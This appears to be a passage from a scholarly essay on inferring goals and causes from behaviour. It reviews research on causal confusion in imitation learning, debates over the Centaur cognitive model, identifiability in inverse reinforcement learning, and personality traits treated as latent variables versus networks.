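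The two accounts overlap, since de Haan and colleagues also blame the shift that the imitator's actions cause. They differ over whether the imitator has to find out which inputs matter or only needs examples from the right situations. Looking for causes reduced the number of expert queries needed on the two control tasks, which supports the first view. The experiment with the cubes also supports it to some extent, because the researchers, not the robot's mistakes, changed the scene. But more varied examples would probably have helped there as well. Chen and colleagues report that training in randomly varied simulations worked about as well as their method but required more resources.

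The dispute was still open in November 2026, when Guo, Dong and colleagues, in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mentioned an earlier paper that attributed the failures to feedback rather than causal confusion. They call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name. They say that each known case has needed its own fix, that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another, and that the general remedy, asking the expert, is expensive.

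Guo and colleagues add a new case. A large robot model proposes an action b, and a human operator sometimes overrides it with a different action h. A small network learns the correction, h − b, so that the robot can later add it to the proposal. It seems sensible to show the small network the proposal it is correcting. But if the network outputs a correction Δ, its error is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h,

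which is also the error of a network that imitates the operator from scratch and outputs b + Δ. The small network can cancel the proposal by copying it with the sign reversed, and then has to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of examples. Guo and colleagues' solution is to hide the proposal from it. With two hours of human data, this raised a robot's success at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

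The experiments are more persuasive than the equation. The large model bases its proposal on images that the small network also receives, so a powerful enough network could reconstruct the proposal and cancel it even when it is hidden. Hiding the proposal probably works because the small network is too weak to reconstruct it.

### When the expert saw more than the imitator

In the cases so far, the imitator had an input it would have done better without, but an imitator can also lack an input that the expert used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drones that film a motorway from above. The film shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights that its driver was watching on the car in front.

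In their numerical example, every variable is 0 or 1. Let Z be the traffic situation that the drone records and L the tail light. The right action is 1 if Z and L are equal and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Z is, so in the film the driver seems to choose at random for each value of Z. A perfect clone therefore chooses 0 and 1 equally often and earns 0.5 on average. Longer films would not help, because the clone already matches the recorded behaviour exactly.

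Zhang and colleagues prove when cloning is safe, given only a diagram of what influences what. Some set of observed variables must account for every connection between the action and the outcome apart from the action's own effects. The tail light violates this condition because it affects both what the driver does and whether doing it is wise. If it affected only the driver's choice, a clone would not need it. The clone could not predict individual choices, but it would do as well as the driver on average by matching their frequencies. Zhang and colleagues also show that knowing the recorded probabilities in detail sometimes makes imitation possible when the diagram alone does not guarantee it.

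### Centaur

Records of human behaviour usually leave out something that influenced it. A psychologist's files show what a participant saw and chose, but not what the participant was thinking. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on such files from 160 experiments. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one person's session, with the instructions, the options, the choices and any feedback. To make Centaur, the researchers further trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices.

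Centaur was tested on participants who were not in its training data. The score for each choice was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for cognitive models that specialists had built for particular kinds of experiment. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 percent for the person's actual choice. Centaur scored better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

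Centaur also predicted people's behavior in experiments outside its training data, Psych-101. That dataset includes a game about spaceships, and Centaur did better than the cognitive model on a version about magic carpets (0.51 compared with 0.61, where lower is better). It also did better than the cognitive model on a gambling task with three options, when the closest task in its training had two (0.42 compared with 0.98). On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92.

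### Does Centaur use the task?

A person's choices in an experiment depend on one another, so someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. In their tests, Centaur beat cognitive models on some tasks even without a description of the task, and did worse than them on others when the earlier choices were missing.

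In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participant's choices, it still beat them on two. They conclude that Centaur does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

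The test with only the choices is the strongest evidence for this. Without instructions, Centaur's input still included the options and the feedback, from which a careful reader could often work out the task. The instruction to answer "J" is a strange test for a model meant to predict what people did, since the rest of the transcript shows people disobeying it. Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it uses some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

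Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of the options and feedback with generic placeholders while keeping the format and earlier choices. This erased 75.7 percent of the models' gains from training, so they did not predict from past choices alone. The figure may overstate how much the models use those details, because the masked text pushed them below chance. Missing information alone should only bring a sensible predictor down to chance, so the unfamiliar placeholders must also have misled them.

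The same study found a limit to such training. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, but on 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best language model not trained on Psych-101.

### Centaur on its own

A model that predicts people one choice at a time is always given their real earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) fed Centaur its own choices instead. In one task, the first of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. People notice after several rounds and switch. Like the brake-light rule, a model that usually repeats the last choice predicts people fairly well, because they switch so rarely, but when fed its own choices it tends to stay with the option it started with.

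Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this task better than Llama did. When it acted alone, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be right. But a simulated participant that earns as much as people do while choosing differently would mislead a psychologist who wanted to study how people choose.

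### Prediction without a theory of the mind

Other critics would object even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that predicting behavior does not explain it, and that explanation is the main aim of cognitive science. They add that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's.

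In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but the method behind Centaur could just as easily fit data showing that they do. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human moves in economic games with 64 percent accuracy and those of an artificial player with only 35 percent, which shows that the trained model has learned something specific to people. This doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the specifics came entirely from the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that matching outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not, and that Centaur's developers need to defend the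 assumption that it can.

Centaur's developers concede part of this. Marcel Binz, the lead author, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind and that he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. He spoke before most of the detailed criticism appeared. The team had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's tests when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

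The Nature paper contains an example of the use Binz had in mind. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not. In these, people had gone against the majority to follow a more reliable expert. The researchers worked out for themselves that the rule was too strict and replaced it with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

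*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) looks for theories in choices that Centaur simulates. It suggests that this approach worked partly because each choice in the task was independent of the last, so Centaur's trouble with sequences did not matter. For tasks further from Centaur's training, it recommends using human participants.

### Assistants as stand-ins for people

Most researchers who simulate people use ordinary chatbots. Developers make these by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training it further to be helpful and correct. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with their further-trained versions on Psych-201, a new collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

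The extra training made predictions of people worse in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but they are growing. In successive generations of the Qwen models, the gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Finished models tend to give more uniform answers, but this alone does not explain the loss, because their most common answer also matched people's less often than before. Binz and colleagues suggest that training towards correct answers overwrites the biases and rules of thumb that base models pick up from human text.

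Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and diagnosis, hardly helped. It changed the results by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments where children and adults are known to behave differently. The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier choices, which may have given the models much of this information in a more useful form.

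Whether further training does this damage depends on what the training rewards. Centaur's training is also a kind of further training, and it improved predictions on unfamiliar tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

### Training on inferred states of mind

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward so that a model had to predict something closer to people's reasons. The model, HumanLM, predicts how a particular person will reply to a news report, a blog post or an email. During training, it writes descriptions, such as "empathy towards victims", of the person's likely belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating. A second language model scores each description by how well it fits the person's real reply, and these scores serve as rewards. HumanLM also learns to reason about these beliefs, goals and other states before writing a reply.

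The test data came from 26,000 people and six sources, including YouTube comments and Amazon book reviews. Another language model scored how well each simulated reply matched the real one, from 0 to 100.

| Training of the same 8-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Imitating real replies | 6.5 |
| Imitating real replies, with invented thoughts added | 8.6 |
| Rewards for matching replies | 10.3 |
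| Rewards for matching replies, with reasoning first | 10.4 |
| Rewards for matching states of mind and replies (HumanLM) | 13.2 |

Imitation made the model worse than no training. The model captured people's tone, but its replies were too long and often took the opposite side from the real person. HumanLM beat the best alternative on each source by 16.3 percent on average, though all the scores are low. Since the methods in the fourth and fifth rows used similar rewards without the states of mind, the states probably account for most of HumanLM's lead.

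In a separate test, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated replies. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41.4 percent of cases, and the two alternatives in 30.6 and 27.9 percent. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9 and 68.6 percent, for the share of people who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.

Nobody asked the people in the training data what they had felt or wanted. The scoring model worked backwards from their replies, so it gave a high score to any description that fitted the reply, whether or not that description gave the person's actual reason. In the same way, either motive would fit the clerk's staying late.

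## Inferring goals from observed actions

Inferring a person's goals from her actions is an anticausal task with hardly any reliable labels. A developer who predicts a disease from X-rays can learn how the disease affects the images from patients with known diagnoses. Researchers who infer goals usually have to assume how goals lead to actions, and if they assume wrongly, they may infer the wrong goals.

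### Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm finds a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem under another name, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

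In the standard setting, a person in state s takes an action a and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). She receives a reward r(s, a), and each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by β, a number between 0 and 1. Her policy, π(a|s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s. In terms of the earlier formula A = φ(M, S, N), the reward is the motive, the state is the situation and φ is the way she plans. Researchers usually assume either that she always takes the best action or that she is noisily rational:

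π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting in the same noisily rational way afterwards, and σ sets how erratic she is.

Google Maps shows why someone might want a reward function rather than a copy of the behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million trips. The resulting reward function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish this use from finding out what people want. A false reward function does no harm if it leads to good routes, but it is useless for learning the travellers' real preferences.

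Bayesian inverse planning applies the same idea to everyday judgement. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people understand each other's actions by inverting a model of how a sensible person would plan. An observer searches over possible goals and weights each by how well it explains the actions and how common it is:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal).

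Suppose that 90 percent of people who want coffee take the left-hand path through a park, and so do 20 percent of those going to the library. If the two goals are equally common, the probability that someone on the left-hand path wants coffee is 82 percent. If only one walker in ten wants coffee, the probability is 33 percent. As with the medical test, the answer depends on how common the causes are.

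### Different rewards for the same behaviour

If we assume people always act optimally, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives it as an example of why inferring rewards from behaviour has no unique answer. Assuming noisy rationality instead removes this difficulty, since a noisily rational person with no preferences would choose at random. But different rewards still fit the same behaviour equally well.

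Suppose a commuter can take bus 5 to her office or bus 7 to the beach, and she takes bus 5 on 90 percent of mornings. She may care only about where she ends up, with the office worth 2.2 and the beach worth 0. Or she may care only about which bus she rides, with bus 5 worth 2.2 and bus 7 worth 0. If σ is 1 and there is no discounting, both rewards predict the 90 percent. But if the bus company swaps the two routes, the first reward predicts that she will take bus 7 to the office on 90 percent of mornings, while the second predicts that she will take bus 5 to the beach just as often.

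The general rule is that a reward r can be replaced by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′)P(s′|s, a) − h(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and h is any function of the state. This change, called potential shaping, pays out part of a later reward in advance and subtracts it when the later moment comes. In the bus example, h is 2.2 at the office and 0 everywhere else, which moves the reward from arriving at the office to boarding the bus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to such a change, however rich the data are. The function h can take any value in each state, so there are as many undetermined numbers as there are states.

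Rawat and Rust mention the extreme case of the reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s), which, with σ equal to 1, always fits the observed behaviour perfectly because it rewards people for doing what they already do. Under this reward, the commuter takes bus 5 because they like taking bus 5.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, for example that staying at home is worth nothing. This assumption determines all the other rewards if they also know β and the transition probabilities. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Its predictions about a new policy or environment may then fail.

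### Observing people in several environments

Swapping the bus routes is an intervention, and the commuter's response would show which of the two rewards was right. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this result into a condition researchers can check.

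In environment i, any reward that explains a noisily rational policy πᵢ must have the form

r(s, a) = σ log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − βᵢ Σ vᵢ(s′)Pᵢ(s′|s, a)

for some unknown function vᵢ. Two people who share a reward but act in different environments therefore give two expressions for the same r(s, a). Setting the expressions equal produces one linear equation for each combination of state and action. If there are |S| states, the unknowns are the |S| values of v₁ and the |S| values of v₂. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1. The one remaining degree of freedom is the constant, which never affects behaviour. Sometimes a single environment is enough if the two people discount the future differently.

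Some rewards remain ambiguous however many environments a researcher uses. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. The commuter may love sunshine, but a researcher can't infer this from her choices, since nothing she does affects the weather. The ambiguity is often harmless. Her love of sunshine, for example, wouldn't affect her choice of bus in another city either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward inferred from two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third, even if it is not the true reward.

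The choice of environments matters as well as the number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. A reward learned in the first works in both, but learning only in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the algorithm choose the environment for each expert demonstration, picking the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are most uncertain.

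In one test, the algorithm could choose from 100 random mazes, all with the same three goals. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a method that cycled through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. In these, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

Villin and colleagues also trained several methods on 100 demonstrations from ten varied environments and tested them in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible reward, multiplied by 100.

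| Method | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| Inferring the reward, with environments chosen by the algorithm | 12.6 |
| Inferring the reward, cycling through all ten environments | 19.6 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 20.0 |
| Inferring the reward from one environment | 24.4 |

Inferring a reward from a single environment was worse than copying the expert. The usual argument for inferring rewards is that goals carry over to new situations better than habits do, but this holds only if the inferred goal is close to the real one. Even with many environments, any part of the reward that none of them reveals can cause errors in a new environment, and more demonstrations don't reduce these errors.

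The simulated expert in these tests was noisily rational in exactly the way the algorithm assumed, and σ was known. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantees also hold for other experts, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. People may fall short in many ways, and their goals are harder to infer when the researcher doesn't know what mistakes they make.

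### Separating goals from planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what can be inferred about a person's goals from their behaviour when the way they plan is also unknown. They represent the person's behaviour as a policy π, their goals as a reward R, and their way of planning as a function p, called the planner, that turns a reward into a policy. A planner and a reward explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

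Suppose a man walks to work on dry days and takes the bus when it rains. Let R be 1 for following this pattern and 0 for doing the opposite. At least three pairs predict his behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What he would want from a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | R | Help with doing what he already does |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −R | Help with doing the opposite |
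| Indifferent: follows this habit whatever the reward | 0 | Nothing |

Watching him in new situations can't separate the first two pairs. The anti-rational planner reverses every preference and the negative reward reverses it back, so both pairs predict the same actions everywhere. New situations can rule out a simple habit. If the buses stopped running, a man with only this habit would still wait at the bus stop when it rained. But one could then add an exception, and a long enough list of habits can reproduce any behaviour. Asking the man what he wants doesn't help either, because his answer is another action, and an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what he wanted.

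Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, then, a person's behaviour doesn't restrict what their reward could be. As a result, whatever a helper does on the person's behalf, the loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to identify the right pair, although scientists regularly use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program. Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. All three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are all close to the simplest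 possible explanation. Reversing any pair (p, R) to get (−p, −R) also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly favours one over the other, even though an anti-rational man with reversed desires seems needlessly complicated.

Human behaviour is very complicated, and its shortest description may well include people's real goals and biases. A preference for simplicity would still not single out the true explanation, because the false ones would be about as simple. The indifferent planner, for example, could compute the policy from that same description and then ignore the reward. The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair had a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few instructions.

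They also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is probably more complex than the false ones, because a realistic planner would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they mention, people would pay different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so choosing a particular planner requires information that the behaviour does not contain.

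People nevertheless often agree about each other's goals. Most would assume, for example, that someone who runs for a train wants to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. A machine would need some of the same assumptions to infer people's goals.

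### When the model of the person is wrong

A researcher who infers goals from actions has to choose a model of how people plan, and any manageable model will be wrong in some respects. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (Jacob Steinhardt, as jsteinhardt, 2018) discusses the consequences. A model is mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the real process. The setting that predicts best may then give false values for hidden variables, such as a person's preferences. More data does not help, because the error comes from the form of the model.

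Steinhardt's example is a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy, without data on the temperature. Suppose half of all days are hot, and customers choose a cold drink 90 percent of the time on hot days and 10 percent of the time on cool ones. Cold drinks then make up half of all sales, so the best-fitting model will infer that customers are indifferent between hot and cold drinks, even though they have a strong preference on any given day. If the data also record who was wearing sunglasses, the model may infer that people with sunglasses have a special taste for cold drinks.

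Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different settings, including those that an intervention would create. The drinks model would fail this test during a heatwave, when it would predict that half of the customers choose cold drinks. To pass, a model would have to be right about every feature of a person's preferences that would affect her actions in at least one of the settings. But the test can't detect a reversed planner with a reversed reward, because that pair predicts the right action in every setting.

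Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong model of human behaviour harms reward inference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the error can be large in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, one can invent a person who behaves almost as the model assumes but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The proof requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

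Hong and colleagues then prove a more hopeful result. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most 2/c times the average difference between the real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how sharply the function curves. Better models of people then guarantee a smaller limit on the error. Many common biases seem to satisfy the concavity condition, though a simple navigation task in their paper violates it.

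One simulation used a grid where a traveller could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a more valuable goal. Travellers who underestimated the risk of slipping were too willing to continue, so an algorithm that assumed they understood the risk would tend to overestimate how much they valued the goal. Small differences between the real and assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

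Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumes pilots are skilled could therefore wrongly infer that the players meant to land somewhere else. As Hong and colleagues made their model of the pilot more like the real players, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell.

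These tests are easier than inferring a person's goals in general, because in each one the algorithm had to infer only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate also object that the theory assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and that it measures error by the distance between parameters. A reward of 0.001 for tea and −0.001 for coffee is very close to the reverse by this measure, but the two represent opposite preferences.

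Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank all possible policies, with 0 meaning identical rankings. They find that a wrong value of σ doesn't affect the ranking, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. But if the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. The discount rate is a realistic source of error, since published estimates for people vary widely.

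A small error in the discount rate can matter so much because potential shaping has no size limit. Suppose a researcher assumes that a person values next year's rewards at 99 percent of this year's. A gain of 99 now and a loss of 100 next year would then cancel out, as would a gain of 99 million and a loss of 100 million. The researcher could add either pair to the person's reward function without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the person really values next year's rewards at 98 percent, the smaller pair is worth 1 and the larger is worth a million, which could outweigh everything else she wants.

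This is a worst case, and few researchers would believe a reward function with such enormous hidden gains and losses. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them. Hong and colleagues' experiments limited the possible rewards by leaving only one number unknown. The two papers are therefore compatible. A researcher who already knows roughly what a person might want can infer that person's goals from behaviour using a somewhat inaccurate model of the person, but this isn't guaranteed to work when the goals could be almost anything.

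### Declared and attributed intentions

A developer could try to avoid these difficulties by training an ordinary classifier on examples labelled with intentions. The meaning of its answers would then depend on who supplied the labels. As with the handwritten digits, the source of the labels also determines whether the prediction is causal or anticausal. Jin and colleagues point out that an intention the author states before writing is a cause of the text, so predicting it from the text is anticausal, while an intention that other people assign after reading is an effect of the text, so predicting it is causal.

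Labels that record declared intentions can look identical in a dataset to labels that record attributed ones, but a model trained on attributed intentions learns to reproduce observers' conclusions about authors. The observers inferred each intention from its effect, the text, using their own assumptions about how people express what they mean. According to the theory of semi-supervised learning, extra unlabelled texts could help a model predict declared intentions but not attributed ones.

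Declared intentions aren't perfect evidence either, because authors can lie or misunderstand themselves. An author who explains a text after writing it may also be interpreting it much as any other reader would.

Suppose 100 employees write "Great, another meeting" to a colleague. Sixty noted beforehand that they meant it sincerely, but annotators label 90 of the messages as sarcastic. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels and given only the words will label every message sarcastic. It will score 90 percent against the annotators' labels and 40 percent against the employees' own. Hiring more annotators would give a more precise estimate of how readers interpret the message, but it would not correct the mistake about what the employees meant.

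## Character as a cause of action or a summary of it

Deciding whether a message was sarcastic means inferring an intention at one moment, whereas a judgement of character covers many actions. After a clerk has stayed late on thirty evenings, her colleagues call her dedicated. They use the word both to predict that she will stay late again and to explain why she stays. The prediction requires only a pattern in her past behaviour, but the explanation is correct only if something in her produces that pattern.

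### Labels that predict without explaining

The psychologist B. F. Skinner warned in 1987 that anyone who turns the adjective "able" into the noun "ability" is in trouble. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) opens its discussion of what psychological tests measure with this remark. The danger is that people will say a girl solves problems because of her ability when their only evidence of the ability is that she solves problems.

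Applied to personality types, the full argument has four steps:

1. Observers derive a personality label from behaviour. They watch someone, or they give her a questionnaire about what she usually does.
2. The label predicts further behaviour, because some behaviours tend to occur together. Someone who shows part of a cluster will probably show the rest.
3. A cause is something that one could set from outside while leaving the rest of the system alone. Nobody can do this to a personality, or knows what to change in a brain to turn one type into another.
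4. The label therefore stands only for regularities in behaviour. "Her personality causes the regularities in her behaviour" then means that the regularities cause themselves, which explains nothing.

The third step does not require a cause to be in one place. Suppose a programmer writing software for a rocket types the strength of gravity as a number wherever the program needs it, instead of storing it in a single variable. Someone could still replace every copy and leave the rest of the program intact, so it does no harm to treat gravity as one variable. Changing a region's climate, however, means changing things like its mountains and coastline, whereas a diagram with an arrow from climate to weather suggests that one could change the climate and leave them where they are. The argument applies even more strongly to personality, because we know roughly which geographical features make a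 desert, but not which features of a person make a given personality.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is too strong. The moon causes tides, though nobody can move it. To call something a cause, we must be able to say what would happen if it were different, and we can often do that for things we can't change separately.

The fourth step also confuses the direction of an inference with the direction of a cause. Suppose personality influences behaviour both this year and next year:

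behaviour this year ← personality → behaviour next year

An observer can infer a person's personality from this year's behaviour, then use it to predict next year's behaviour. The first step is anticausal, but it doesn't require behaviour to cause personality, so there is no circularity.

Defenders of personality as a cause also argue that when many behaviours correlate, they probably share causes. One can treat those shared causes as a single variable, especially if they affect all the behaviours in a similar way. Averaging the behaviours then measures the variable approximately, because the influences peculiar to each behaviour tend to cancel out. Species are a precedent, since people once explained an animal's form by a hidden essence that they knew only from its effects, and biologists later found DNA.

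This defence shows that a trait could be a cause, but not that any particular trait is one. As with storks and births, the correlation could have another explanation, such as the behaviours influencing each other. The sceptic is also still right to warn that a manager who thinks of dedication as one thing inside the clerk may expect one measure, such as a bonus, to increase all the behaviour called dedication.

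### Traits as hidden causes

Psychologists usually write the common-cause view as an equation. If θ is a person's level of a trait and Xⱼ is her answer to question j of a test, then

Xⱼ = λⱼθ + εⱼ.

The number λⱼ measures how strongly the trait affects that answer, and εⱼ represents everything else that affects it. The trait is a latent variable, which means researchers don't observe it directly. If it fully explains why the answers correlate, the answers should be uncorrelated among people with the same level of the trait.

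*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) distinguishes models in which a variable causes its indicators from models in which it only summarises them. Dominance is an example of a cause, since being dominant makes people more likely to agree with "I would make a good military leader". Socioeconomic status is an example of a summary, since a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it. Borsboom (2006) points out that Big Five personality scores (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) are also summaries when researchers calculate them by principal component analysis. The scores are then weighted totals of people's answers, so they can't have caused those answers.

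Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual model makes sense only if the latent variable is real. An estimate of someone's intelligence can be wrong only if their intelligence has a true value. But a good fit does not show that the variable exists. If people toss coins and a researcher records the results as test answers, a standard latent-variable model fits perfectly. The form of the variable is also uncertain. A model with five continuous factors can produce the same averages, variances and correlations as one that sorts people into six types, so those statistics alone can't distinguish the Big Five from a "Big Six" typology.

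Borsboom and colleagues think that even if a latent trait is real, the standard model supports only claims about differences between people. It can support the claim that Einstein scored higher than John because he was more intelligent, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence produced his answers. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

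Height is different because it works the same way within a person as between people. Einstein could reach a higher shelf in platform shoes, just as a taller man could without them. Nobody has shown that traits work like this. In simulations that Borsboom and colleagues describe, individuals had different numbers of factors behind their changes over time, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the population very well. Studies that followed real people over time have also found patterns that differ substantially from the Big Five.

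One of their reasons is weaker. They argue that a stable trait can't cause anything within a person because it doesn't vary there, and a constant can't be a cause. But someone may carry a gene variant from birth and become ill because of it. Doctors can say so because they know what the variant does in the body. Personality traits mostly lack a known process of this kind. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

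### Traits as networks

Cramer and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium*, suggest that liking parties and liking people go together because the first depends on the second. They reject the idea that extraversion causes both. On their view, a trait is a group of feelings, thoughts and behaviours that influence each other strongly enough to settle into a stable pattern.

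The accounts make different predictions about an intervention. Suppose party-going and talking to strangers each have a correlation of 0.7 with extraversion, and that extraversion is their only connection. Their correlation with each other is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If we observe that a man's party-going is two standard deviations above average, we should expect his talking to strangers to be about one standard deviation above average. But if a friend drags a shy man to that many parties, we should expect no change in how often he talks to strangers elsewhere, because the friend has changed an effect of extraversion without changing extraversion itself.

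| What extraversion is | Effect of getting a shy man to go to parties |
|---|---|
| A hidden common cause | He goes to more parties, but his other behaviour stays the same |
| A network | The change spreads to whatever party-going influences |
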